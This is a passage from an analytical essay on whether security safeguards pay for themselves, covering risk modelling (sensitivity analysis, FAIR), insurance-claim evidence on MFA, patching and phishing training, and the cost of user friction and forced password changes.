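The calculations so far use guesses as if they were facts. NIST built a more cautious procedure into software for choosing protective measures for buildings. The user starts with best guesses, then varies selected inputs to see how the answer changes, and finally runs a simulation.

Varying the inputs is called sensitivity analysis. The one-minute sign-in check loses $19,000 a year if the best guesses are right. Each row below varies one input over an illustrative range and keeps the others at their best guesses.

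| Input | Low value | Net benefit | High value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per employee per day | 15 seconds | $14,000 | 2 minutes | −$63,000 |
| Yearly chance of the loss | 2% | −$43,000 | 10% | $21,000 |
| Size of the loss | $1 million | −$39,000 | $4 million | $21,000 |
| Share of loss removed | 20% | −$39,000 | 60% | $1,000 |
| Licence price | $8,000 | −$17,000 | $12,000 | −$21,000 |

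The time the check takes matters most, and the firm could measure it in a week with a few volunteers. The licence price matters least, although the firm can find it out most exactly. Suppose the firm thinks that 15 seconds and two minutes are equally likely. Without a trial, it should not buy, because the average net benefit is −$24,500. With a trial, it has an even chance of finding that the check is fast, in which case it buys and gains $14,000. Otherwise it does not buy. The trial is therefore worth up to $7,000 for a one-year decision. Stogner and Voicu recommend this kind of calculation because it shows which estimates are worth improving and which would not change the decision.

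Sensitivity analysis of this kind misses cases where several guesses are wrong at once. Holding the time at one minute and giving each of the other three uncertain inputs three equally likely values (low, best guess and high) produces 27 combinations. The check pays for itself in nine of them. The average net benefit is about −$6,000, better than the −$19,000 from the best guesses, because the chance and the size of the loss can both rise further than they can fall.

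This average assumes that the inputs vary independently. But a firm that attracts professional criminals may suffer both more break-ins and more expensive ones. If the chance and the size of the loss are always low together or high together, the average net benefit over the same ranges becomes about $10,000, so the firm should now buy the check.

A Monte Carlo simulation does the same thing on a larger scale. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Security analysts often combine it with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which breaks risk into parts that are easier to estimate. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The frequency combines attempts and their chance of success, as in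 Gordon and Loeb's model. The magnitude consists of direct losses, such as repairs and lost work, and secondary losses that follow only some incidents, such as fines or customers who leave.

The illustrative firm's 5% could come from ten serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success. Its $2 million could be $1.2 million of direct loss plus a 40% chance of another $2 million in fines and lost business. An analyst would estimate each of these figures as a range. Under FAIR, analysts can choose their data sources and the shape of each range, and those with good figures for the number of attempts need not break that number down further.

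The result is a range of losses with a probability for each. The analyst can use it to make statements such as "there is a 50% probability of losing more than $100,000 in the next 12 months", and to distinguish frequent small losses from rare huge ones. Soo Hoo had criticised the single yearly figure for hiding that distinction. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) places the effect of safeguards in a later stage, after the analyst has worked out the risk. To test whether the sign-in check pays, the analyst would run the simulation with and without it and compare the difference in losses with the $59,000.

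### The objection that the inputs are invented

A simulation can make guesses look like measurements. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) simulated losses from the 2023 cyberattack on the casino company MGM Resorts 10,000 times. It reported an average of $92.58 million and a 5% chance of exceeding $122.03 million. The standard deviation across runs was $16.87 million, so the random draws alone make the average uncertain by about $170,000. Running the simulation again would probably change the last digit of the average. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not correct a wrong input range.

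Schneier had objected to the whole method in *Security ROI* (2008). He agreed that a company should compare costs and benefits, but thought the comparison was "mostly bunk in practice" for computer security, because the data were poor and threats changed before anyone could collect more. In his example, an embarrassing incident costs $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, which justifies spending $2,000. If the finance director thinks the incident would cost only $10 million, the budget halves. If a vendor finds a web page with odds of 1 in 1,000, a product that costs ten times as much looks worthwhile. Nobody can show that the director or the vendor is wrong. ENISA reprinted the example and warned that people can easily manipulate the calculation to justify a decision they have already made.

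Dekker (2025) went further in *Uncertainty in security*, arguing that people in computer security often know too little even to guess the probabilities, and that calculating risk works only over short periods and in well-defined, isolated settings. If he is right, replacing a single number with a range does not help much, because nobody knows where the range should end either.

A rough estimate can still settle a decision. The National Bureau of Standards had analysts round their estimates to powers of ten, then refine the few that mattered when choosing safeguards. In its 1979 guideline, the Bureau considered a payment system in which between 100 and 1,000 people knew how to divert someone else's cheque. It reasoned that this would happen much more often than once in thirty years but probably much less often than once in ten days. On its rough scale, that left once in three years or once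 in a hundred days. If a safeguard pays at both frequencies, or at neither, analysts can decide whether to buy it without refining the estimate.

An ALE estimate that spans a factor of ten is too rough to show whether the sign-in check is worth its cost. If the true ALE could be anywhere from about $32,000 to $316,000, the check might need to remove anywhere from 19% to 187% of the loss to break even. But if the check cost $1,000 a year, it would need to remove at most about 3% of the loss, and the uncertainty would hardly matter.

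A firm that pays $59,000 a year for the check is acting as if the check reduces expected annual losses by at least that much, even if nobody has calculated the reduction. Writing down an estimate at least lets a colleague dispute it.

Manipulation is a more practical problem. Schneier's remedy was to put the buyer's own numbers into the vendor's formula and treat the result as a general guide. ENISA similarly preferred a firm's own records to a vendor's study. For example, a website that has suffered six denial-of-service attacks in five years would use a rate of 1.2 a year. But six attacks are a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6 a year. Records help even less with rare events, since a firm with a 5% yearly chance of a major break-in would wait twenty years on average to see one.

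## How much risk do common safeguards remove?

Researchers can pool records from thousands of firms to make up for the shortage of incidents at any one firm, but comparing different firms creates other problems. In *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme asked which security measures reduce harm and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence".

They also showed how simple comparisons can mislead. Suppose a safeguard halves a bank's yearly chance of a break-in from 40% to 20%, and every bank has it. No bakery has it, but criminals mostly ignore bakeries, so only 5% of bakeries suffer a break-in each year. Anyone who compares firms with and without the safeguard will think it quadruples the risk. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor, here the criminals' interest, affects both who has the safeguard and who suffers the loss. Confounding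 can also make a useless safeguard look good if mostly careful firms buy it.

### Attack surface and patching

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, got further by adding reports from insurers, brokers and security companies, which hear about losses that never become public. They included studies that used data from real systems facing real attackers and related security measures to outcomes that mattered to the whole organisation, such as insurance claims. They excluded studies from before 2017, which left 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, with 128 variables between them. The studies measured things too differently to average meaningfully, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar variables and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top.

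Their criteria excluded tests on paper, such as one in which researchers drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 affected at least one of four imaginary firms. Following the UK government's Cyber Essentials rules would have wholly or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. But the researchers assumed that firms install patches promptly, and attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random, exploiting only about 5% of known ones.

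The best predictor of security incidents was an organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could try to break into, such as open network ports and remote-access pages. Attack surface partly reflects size. Among companies that host websites, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of insurance claims. Firms won't shrink to reduce their risk, so attack surface's first place in the ranking overstates what a security manager can achieve.

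How quickly a firm installs security patches came second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim. Those running software that its maker no longer supported had 3.69 times the odds of a claim. These are correlations too, but Woods and Seymour gave them more weight because patching works by a well-understood mechanism, closing holes that attackers are known to use.

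The largest effect in the review came from the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both claims and notices that a claim might follow as incidents. For each safeguard, it divided the chance of an incident among firms without the safeguard by the chance among firms with it. The third column below converts this ratio into the share of incidents the safeguard would remove if it caused the whole difference.

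| Safeguard | Ratio | Implied reduction | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 82% | 96% |
| Control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 66% | 35% |
| Advanced security software on each device | 2.23 | 55% | 82% |
| Security monitoring centre | 2.19 | 54% | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 54% | 24% |
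| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 43% | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 36% | 53% |
| Testing of email attachments before delivery | 1.56 | 36% | 75% |
| Multi-factor login for remote, administrator and critical access | 1.44 | 31% | not given |

The implied reductions are implausibly large. Multiplied together, the first six would cut incidents about 300-fold. Marsh warned readers not to multiply the ratios, because firms that have one safeguard tend to have the others, so each ratio includes some of the others' effect. The patching figures also look odd, because the target for high-severity flaws has a higher ratio than the target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. This is probably because only the most diligent quarter of firms set the high-severity target, and they do many other things well.

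The figure for hardening depends on a comparison with the 4% of firms that lacked it. If the overall incident rate of 9.6% applies to the firms that answered this question, about 8% of those with hardening had an incident, compared with about 45% of those without. The firms without it probably had many other problems. The ratio also doesn't measure how much risk the other 96% would remove by spending more on hardening.

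Ratios can also make a small risk look important. In 2023 the insurer At-Bay reported yearly claim rates of 0.19% for firms that ran their own Microsoft email servers and 0.07% for firms on Google's cloud email. The first rate is 2.7 times the second, but the difference is 1.2 claims a year per thousand firms. If a claim costs $100,000, switching would save the average firm $120 a year.

### The puzzle of multi-factor login

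Multi-factor authentication (MFA) means sign-in checks such as texted codes. It ranks last in the table, which is hard to reconcile with studies of individual accounts, where it appears nearly perfect.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates that multifactor authentication (MFA) reduces the rate of account takeovers by 99.22%, from 1.0071% to 0.0079%. Microsoft cannot count takeovers directly, since many victims just change their password and tell nobody. Specialists instead reviewed business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and confirmed 15,195 takeovers of accounts without MFA and 1,525 of accounts with it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of takeovers the specialists had seen, and scaled up the counts.

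The confirmed takeovers alone imply a reduction of about 91%. The rest comes from the scaling, which relies on an estimate that the specialists had seen a far larger share of takeovers where MFA was on. Microsoft also did not assign MFA at random, so customers who turned it on may have been more careful in other ways. Meyer and colleagues also reported that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but so did 98.99% of accounts without it.

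A second test avoids some of these problems. Among 7,861 accounts with MFA on which attackers had tried a leaked password, MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text failed 1.66% of the time and app notifications 0.97%. Google's 2019 percentages, which fell to 76% for text codes against targeted attacks, also cover only attacked accounts, so they can be compared with the 98.6% but not with the 99.22%, which covers all accounts.

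In the claims data, firms that required MFA in all three of the situations Marsh asked about had only 31% fewer incidents. Taken singly, two of the three requirements were associated with more incidents. Firms that required MFA for administrators, for example, had slightly more than firms that did not. Marsh published only its ten strongest results and the one for MFA, which was weaker than those ten. Some unpublished safeguards may have done worse, so Woods and Seymour went a little too far in describing MFA as the least effective of the eleven safeguards Marsh tested. The difference between 31% and 99% still needs to be explained.

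Incomplete rollout may be one reason MFA doesn't remove more risk. Suppose a firm has 1,000 accounts and 50 lack MFA. MFA would still stop about 94% of takeovers if attackers picked accounts at random, but it might stop hardly any if they looked for the 50 unprotected ones. In an interview for Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, Daniel Woods, who now works for Coalition, said that some accounts cannot use MFA and others are left unprotected even where a firm says it enforces the rule. He traced roughly 40% to 60% of incidents to stolen logins on devices without enforced MFA.

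MFA also protects only against the use of stolen logins. If stolen logins cause 30% of a firm's incidents and MFA stops 99% of those, total incidents fall by about 30%, almost exactly what Marsh found. The 99% figure and Marsh's may not conflict, since the first covers account takeovers and the second covers all of a firm's incidents.

Woods and Seymour also suggested that Marsh's clients, many of them large, face more skilful attackers, but this can't fully explain the ratio of 1.44. A safeguard that stopped 76% of attacks, Google's figure for targeted ones, would have a ratio above 4. Later improvements by attackers can't explain the result either, because Marsh's claims date from 2020 and 2021. Attackers have certainly improved since then. In early 2026, NetDiligence's Ransomware Advisory Board, a panel of forensics firms and law-enforcement partners, observed that attackers routinely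 get past weak forms of MFA, such as text and email codes.

The clearest sign of confounding comes from a 2022 study of ransomware victims by the security firms Arete and Cyentia. Victims with MFA paid the ransom 69% of the time, and victims without it 81%. A login check does not restore locked files, so the firms with MFA were probably better run and could recover more easily. However, this kind of confounding makes MFA look better than it is. MFA would look worse than it is if the firms using it were more tempting targets, like the banks with their safeguard. That is plausible, since large firms file more claims and may also be more likely to require MFA for administrators, but Marsh tested each safeguard separately and did not adjust for firm size.

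Incomplete rollout and other routes of attack seem to be the main explanations, because both would occur even if every firm faced the same attackers. No study has yet measured how much each contributes.

### How well firms use what they have

By 2025, between 90% and 100% of firms in Marsh's data used MFA, and 91% had endpoint detection, software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an intrusion, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). When almost every firm has a safeguard, comparing those firms with the few that lack it reveals little. In its second study, published that August, Marsh therefore looked at how thoroughly firms used each safeguard.

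Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each extra 25% of computers covered by endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. At that rate, a firm that extended coverage from a quarter of its machines to all of them would cut its risk by about 27%. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that firms did better still if they let the software block threats instead of only reporting them. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower chance of a breach than other MFA. These effects are more believable than the 2023 ratios, which were much larger.

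Marsh also found that firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident, although rehearsals mainly prepare people for what to do afterwards. Marsh's explanation is that drills expose weaknesses and prompt firms to fix them. It is just as likely that well-run firms both hold drills and have fewer incidents, much as they have MFA and pay fewer ransoms, so these correlations should be read with caution.

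The benefit of backups also depends on whether a firm can recover with them. Arete and Cyentia found that victims with and without backups paid the ransom equally often, but victims that were able to recover paid 65% of the time, against 84% for the rest. Backups can't help with stolen data, either. Coalition's figures for 2025, reported in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), show that attacks that only locked files cost $138,000 on average. Attacks that also stole data cost an average of $299,000 and made up 70% of ransomware claims.

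A firm can use the same data as a rough starting point for its own budget. Of more than 100,000 policyholders, 1.54% filed a claim in the year, and the average loss was $116,000, so the expected loss was about $1,800 per policyholder. By that figure, a safeguard that costs $5,000 a year could not pay for itself for an average policyholder even if it prevented every loss. The true expected loss is higher, because claims leave out incidents that firms absorb themselves and harm to people who never claim. It also varies widely with a firm's size.

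Firms whose virtual private network (VPN) for remote staff had a login page open to the public internet were three to four times as likely as other firms to suffer an incident. If the open page caused the whole difference, closing it would remove two-thirds to three-quarters of such a firm's risk. Firms with remote desktop software open to the internet were three to eight times as likely to suffer an incident.

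Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports a similar pattern among At-Bay's clients. Attackers got in through VPNs in 38% of ransomware intrusions in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. These shares would be high anyway if most firms used a VPN, so they don't measure the risk a VPN adds. Coalition's average claim fell by 19%, while At-Bay's rose to a record $221,000. A firm that uses an industry average for its own estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

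### The trial of phishing training

The evidence on phishing training is stronger than the evidence on most safeguards, because a few large employers have tested it in randomised trials. In the common "embedded" form, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link immediately sees a lesson. UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different messages. Clicking led to an error page in the control group and to a lesson in the other four. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and its content was either generic or about that email.

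*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that trained groups clicked less often on phishing emails, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. After adjustment for the message, the month and earlier failures, a trained employee was 9.5% less likely to click. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a link to reset their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

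Even the 9.5% figure may overstate the protection, because an attacker often needs only one click. Suppose an attacker sends the weak password email to 200 employees, and each decides independently whether to click. Training would reduce the chance of at least one click from about 97% to 96%.

Employees who had finished the hospital's compulsory annual course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Because everyone had to take the course, this part of the study had no untrained group, so it shows only that having taken the course recently made no difference.

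Few people paid attention to the embedded lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one and did not finish it, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Completion rates were only 16% for the generic interactive lesson and 24% for the one about the email itself.

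Ho and colleagues doubted that self-selection explained the whole 19%, because people who completed static lessons showed no such advantage. Each additional static lesson completed was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failing. Their argument has some force, but finishing a static lesson required only scrolling down and pressing a button, whereas the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, so different kinds of people may have finished each.

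A 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another company, published in 2022, found that embedded training made people slightly more likely to fail phishing tests. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found that training had a small benefit, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a large reproduction of earlier work, found training ineffective.

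Defenders of training mostly reply that these trials tested the wrong kind of training. Proofpoint, which supplied the lessons used in San Diego, said the results were predictable given research on how people learn, and offered advice on how to train people better. In *Phishing Training for Employees*, a July 2026 guide from the training company Hoxhunt, Baker argues for continuous practice instead of annual courses. But the San Diego staff had both monthly practice and an annual course.

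Studies from outside the industry also report positive results. Schöni, Roch and colleagues (2025) found that participants detected more phishing emails after training, but detecting them in a study is easier than on a busy day at work. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a programme that sent employees more than 13,000 fake emails over 12 months, starting with a baseline round before any training. No one received the same message twice, and click rates can range from 2% to 31% depending on the message, so a fall over time might mean only that the later emails were less tempting. Ho and colleagues insist on a control group for this reason.

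A better defence of training is that it may have benefits besides reducing clicks. Ho and colleagues did not measure whether it made staff report suspicious emails faster, and a few quick reports can protect everyone else. Woods thinks that lessons on newer tricks, such as persuading an employee to install remote-control software, have reduced claims, though there is no agreed definition of advanced training. The trials don't rule out that a better product could work, but they don't support buying the usual one to reduce clicks, especially once a firm counts its employees' time.

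### What claims, scans, surveys and trials can show

Insurance claims record real losses, which a cost-benefit test requires, but they omit attacks that a firm contains without filing a claim, and they cover only firms that buy insurance. Network scans cover many more firms and do not depend on honest reporting, but they detect only systems that face the internet. This may help explain why attack surface and patching rank so high, since researchers can measure both from outside. Evidence for a safeguard inside the network may be weak only because few people have been able to study it.

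Surveys can cover safeguards inside a firm. In a survey of Israeli firms that Woods and Seymour reviewed, 80% of firms without six basic measures had suffered an attack, compared with 42% of those with all six. But surveys rely on firms' own reports, and a firm applying for insurance has a reason to overstate its security. If some firms report a safeguard they don't have, its measured effect will shrink.

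Only randomised trials deal properly with confounding, and so far they have measured clicks instead of losses. Losses are rare, so a trial that measured them would need many firms. At Coalition's claim rate, detecting a safeguard that cuts claims by a fifth would take about 45,000 firms for a year, half of them without the safeguard. A large insurer has that many clients, but, as Woods put it, "No one wants to be in the control group".

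Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Microsoft and Google measured their own login checks, and a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product fails. Few industry reports go through outside review, and details can change between published versions. Marsh's first press release on its 2025 study ranked response planning fourth and did not mention hardening, while the version on its website ranks planning fifth and puts hardening in the top four.

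Insurers' interests are better aligned with their clients' than security vendors' are, because insurers pay when a safeguard fails, while vendors at most guarantee their own product (Pain and Romanosky, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, 2026). But some insurers also sell security. One of them, At-Bay, named managed detection the most effective safeguard against ransomware in *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025). Coalition argues in its claims report that more security tools have not made businesses safer and that its own "Active Insurance" will.

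Woods and Seymour were somewhat reassured that their top two safeguards, reducing the attack surface and patching quickly, are hard to package and sell. Insurers' prices are another check, because an insurer that knew how much each safeguard reduced losses could charge careful clients much less than careless ones. But Pain and Romanosky found that insurers still struggle to distinguish clients by risk.

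## What does friction cost, and how do people respond to it?

Most staff in the San Diego trial did not finish their phishing lessons, and that may have been the right choice. People who find a safeguard too much trouble tend to skip it or work around it, so it protects less than its designers expected.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users are usually right to reject security advice, because everyone is supposed to follow it every day even though only a few people fall victim to an attack in any year. Security experts had long blamed laziness or ignorance when users chose weak passwords or ignored warnings.

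Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user then loses six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Security advice that takes longer than that to follow each day uses more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack. If it stops only half of them, the limit is about half a second. This is the usual comparison of a safeguard's cost with the expected loss it prevents, with the user's time in place of money.

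He applied this test to advice about reading web addresses. Phishing sites often use addresses that look almost right, such as "PayPal" with the digit 1 in place of the last letter. Users have to learn another rule for each new trick. Herley took phishing to hit 0.37% of users a year and again assumed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up, which averages 2.22 minutes a year per user. A user who spent one minute a day checking addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times that average. If an hour is valued at $14.50, twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost $15.9 billion a year across 180 million American adults online. Phishing cost $96 million in victims' time and about $60 million in stolen money.

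Herley mistakenly gave 0.36 seconds a day as the limit for advice that halves the risk of phishing. That limit applies to advice that removes the risk entirely. The limit for advice that halves it is 0.18 seconds a day, which makes his case slightly stronger.

In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), Herley granted that a strong password is harder to guess, but said it was unclear whether the benefit outweighed the burden on users. A typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so a ban on reuse would nearly quadruple the number to remember. A six-digit PIN is strong enough if the site locks the account after a few wrong guesses. Greater strength matters mainly when a thief has stolen the site's password file and can test guesses without limit. A stronger password doesn't protect against a fake sign-in page or a program that records keystrokes.

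His view that unique passwords reduce risk only slightly is harder to defend now. Attackers now try leaked passwords on other sites, as they did on thousands of the Microsoft accounts that Meyer and colleagues studied. Unique passwords also take less effort than they used to, because password managers can create and store a different one for each site. NIST now requires sites to allow password managers.

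Herley's last case was the warning that a browser shows when it cannot verify a site's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, so they did not trigger the warning. Nearly all warnings came from honest sites with expired or mismatched certificates, and Herley knew of no user who had been saved by one. But he thought that attackers avoided certificates because they didn't want to trigger the warning. If so, the warnings were deterring some attacks, and counting only the attacks they caught would miss that benefit.

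### Other people's losses, rare losses and the value of time

Users don't bear all the harm from attacks. A US rule limits a customer's liability for most unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if the customer reports the loss within two days, and some banks refund everything. Customers therefore have little reason to work to prevent a theft the bank will cover. This explains why they ignore security advice, but the advice can still be worthwhile because it can prevent losses to the bank. Herley's phishing calculation already allows for this, since he counted the whole $60 million as if users had paid it.

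The objection is stronger in a workplace. At the illustrative firm of 200 people, the 15-second sign-in check reduces expected loss by $40,000 a year, or $200 per employee, and takes each employee 55 minutes a year, worth $55. The firm gains, but the employees do the work and get almost none of the benefit. An employee who avoids the check may therefore be acting rationally, even though the firm is right to want it.

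Rare, large losses can also change the result. Suppose that in Herley's first example one victim in a hundred also loses $50,000 that nobody refunds. That adds $5 a year to the average user's expected loss and, at $14.50 an hour, raises the justified effort from one second a day to more than four. Many people would pay more than $5 a year to avoid that risk, for the same reason they buy insurance. Herley complained that experts quote the worst case, which for phishing is 270 times the average harm. He was right to use the average, but it has to include rare disasters, which a small sample of victims can easily miss.

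These comparisons depend little on the exact value of users' time. The one-second limit compares hours with hours, so it doesn't require a wage. When the loss is money, time needs a dollar value, but spending a minute a day reading addresses would be worthwhile only if an hour were worth less than six cents. A few scattered seconds may be worth less than their share of an hourly wage, because nobody can use them for anything else, while time lost to an interruption during difficult work may be worth more.

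Herley's assumption of a minute a day is easier to dispute. Someone who checked the address only when an email asked for a password, say for two seconds once a week, would spend 104 seconds a year. On Herley's figures, the average user's yearly phishing losses are worth about 216 seconds of their time. The weekly check would be worthwhile if it prevented about half of those losses. Herley recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk.

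In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested how well people weigh a safeguard's protection against the time it takes to use. They recruited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. Each participant learned the risk of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk sign-in codes sent by text would remove (50% or 90%), then chose whether to turn the codes on. A script "hacked" accounts at random and emptied them. The researchers timed the sign-ins and valued the time at each participant's estimated wage.

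Slightly more than half of the choices were the best ones financially. At medium risk, 58% of participants chose correctly in the first round and 69% in the second. People did much worse at the lowest risk, where the codes halved a 1% risk of losing $5. That saves 2.5 cents on average, or about 12 seconds of minimum-wage time, so many of the mistakes there were probably decisions to turn the codes on. Participants also tended to stick with their first choice. These results don't fit Herley's picture of users who understand their risks better than experts do, even though the researchers told participants the odds, an advantage real users lack. Herley's calculation can still be right, because whether advice is worth following doesn't depend on how people decide.

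### The compliance budget

Herley's test applies to each piece of advice separately, but the demands on users add up. When he wrote, the US government's computer emergency team offered the public 51 security tips, each at least a page long.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the benefits to themselves against the burden, including burdens they only anticipated. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people accept this burden up to a threshold, after which compliance falls. They called this limited willingness a compliance budget and advised organisations to use it where compliance matters most.

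A rule can therefore pass a cost-benefit test when assessed on its own and still do harm. Suppose a new rule takes ten seconds a day, which costs about $37 per employee a year at $60 an hour, and removes $60 of expected loss, for an apparent gain of $23. If employees have already reached their limit, they may respond by no longer checking the recipient before they send a confidential file. If that check also took ten seconds and removed $150 of expected loss, employees spend the same amount of time as before, and the firm is $90 worse off per employee. The $150 belongs in the term for losses that the safeguard itself adds.

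Herley compared the problem to villagers overgrazing a common pasture. Every department or website that writes a rule draws on the same limited supply of users' attention, and none of them bears the burden.

The idea of a compliance budget is plausible, but 17 interviews cannot show how large the budget is or how much adding one rule reduces compliance with another. People may also drop the most annoying rule instead of the least useful one, and a manager would need to know which they drop before using the budget to plan.

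### Workarounds

Employees who cannot refuse a rule openly often find a way around it. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees and found that they broke security policies mainly because the policies conflicted with their productive work. Beautement and colleagues had earlier found that employees routinely ignored orders to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and portable drives.

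Some people get around a rule while technically complying with it. In a 1999 study of password users, half of those who answered a questionnaire said they linked their passwords through a common element, and many just changed "name1" to "name2". Another user's system kept a list of a fixed number of his old passwords and blocked him from reusing them. He changed his password repeatedly until his favourite dropped off the list, then went back to it.

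Attackers can exploit people's impatience too. Some sign-in systems send a request to the user's phone that the user can approve with a tap. An attacker who has the password can trigger request after request until the user approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts systems that only ask for approval. The user must transfer a code between the phone and the sign-in page, which takes more effort but is harder to do without thinking.

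When people work around a safeguard, they still face some of its friction, but it protects much less. A firm that tests a safeguard on cooperative volunteers will therefore probably overestimate how much loss the safeguard prevents.

### Forced password changes

For decades, many organisations made users change their passwords every few months so that an attacker who had learned a password would lose access at the next change. Even in principle, the benefit is limited. If users change passwords every 90 days, a password stolen at a random moment stays valid for 45 days on average, and an attacker who needs only a day will nearly always finish before the change. The rule can stop only attackers who wait, or who want to keep reading someone's email for months.

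It also assumes that the attacker cannot guess the new password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, using 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. They cracked as many passwords as they could, then used the 7,752 accounts where they had cracked at least one password and had a later one to look for.

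They then wrote a list of 534 small edits, such as replacing a 1 with a 2 or moving the digits to the front. A program applied up to three edits in a row to an old password and checked whether the result matched a later one. It learned which edits to try first from four-fifths of the accounts, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Schneier on Security's *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea* gives the example of a user who changes "tarheels#1" to "tarheels#11" and then to "tarheels#111".

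With unlimited guesses, the program found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. When guesses were limited, as on a live sign-in page, it succeeded in 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. Even among the fifth of accounts with the strongest passwords, it broke 40%, perhaps because people who had put effort into one good password did not want to invent another.

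The 41% figure is probably too high for the whole university, because the study left out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack. If none of those had predictable successors, the share would be about 31%. But the list of edits was far from complete, so the study may also have missed some predictable successors. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they could not tell whether the rule made people choose weaker passwords.

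Their results alone do not show that the rule was useless, since changing a password would still shut out about four in five attackers who had only ten guesses. The case against the rule also depends on friction and on how quickly attackers act. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who must change their passwords four times a year, and each change takes five minutes, including time lost to forgotten passwords. At $60 an hour, the rule costs $20,000 a year. If thieves steal ten passwords a year and use eight of them immediately, the rule can stop at most four-fifths of the other two attacks, or 1.6 a year. It pays only if the attacks it stops would have cost an average of more than $12,500 each. A firm could get some of that benefit more cheaply by requiring a change only when it suspects a theft. Maynooth University's *Why password security rules don't work* says that an organisation whose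 password file leaks should tell everyone to change their passwords immediately.

British government guidance changed first, advising against regular password changes in 2015. Emma W explained the decision for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *The problems with forcing regular password expiry* in October 2016. When forced to change a password, users pick a similar one, reuse one from elsewhere or write the new one down. They also forget it, so they lose working time and the help desk has to reset it. She recommended other defences, such as showing users when someone last tried to sign in to their account so that they can report attempts they did not make.

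Emma W also argued that more frequent password changes make accounts more vulnerable overall. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the rule's burden outweighs its benefit. In *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues surveyed people about what they did when a password expired, and questioned the common belief that they switch to simpler passwords or reuse more of them. But people may not describe their own habits accurately.

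UKAuthority's *Benefits are not enough to justify the disruptions* reports that the NCSC also argues that an apparent need for regular password changes is a sign of a larger problem. For example, staff may be sharing passwords because they have no practical way to share information securely. A scheduled change would briefly interrupt the sharing but not remove the reason for it.

In the United States, NIST's 2017 guidelines discouraged services from requiring periodic password changes but did not forbid it. The current version, SP 800-63B-4, published on 31 July 2025, changed "should not" to "shall not", so a service that still requires periodic changes does not conform to the guidelines. Services must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

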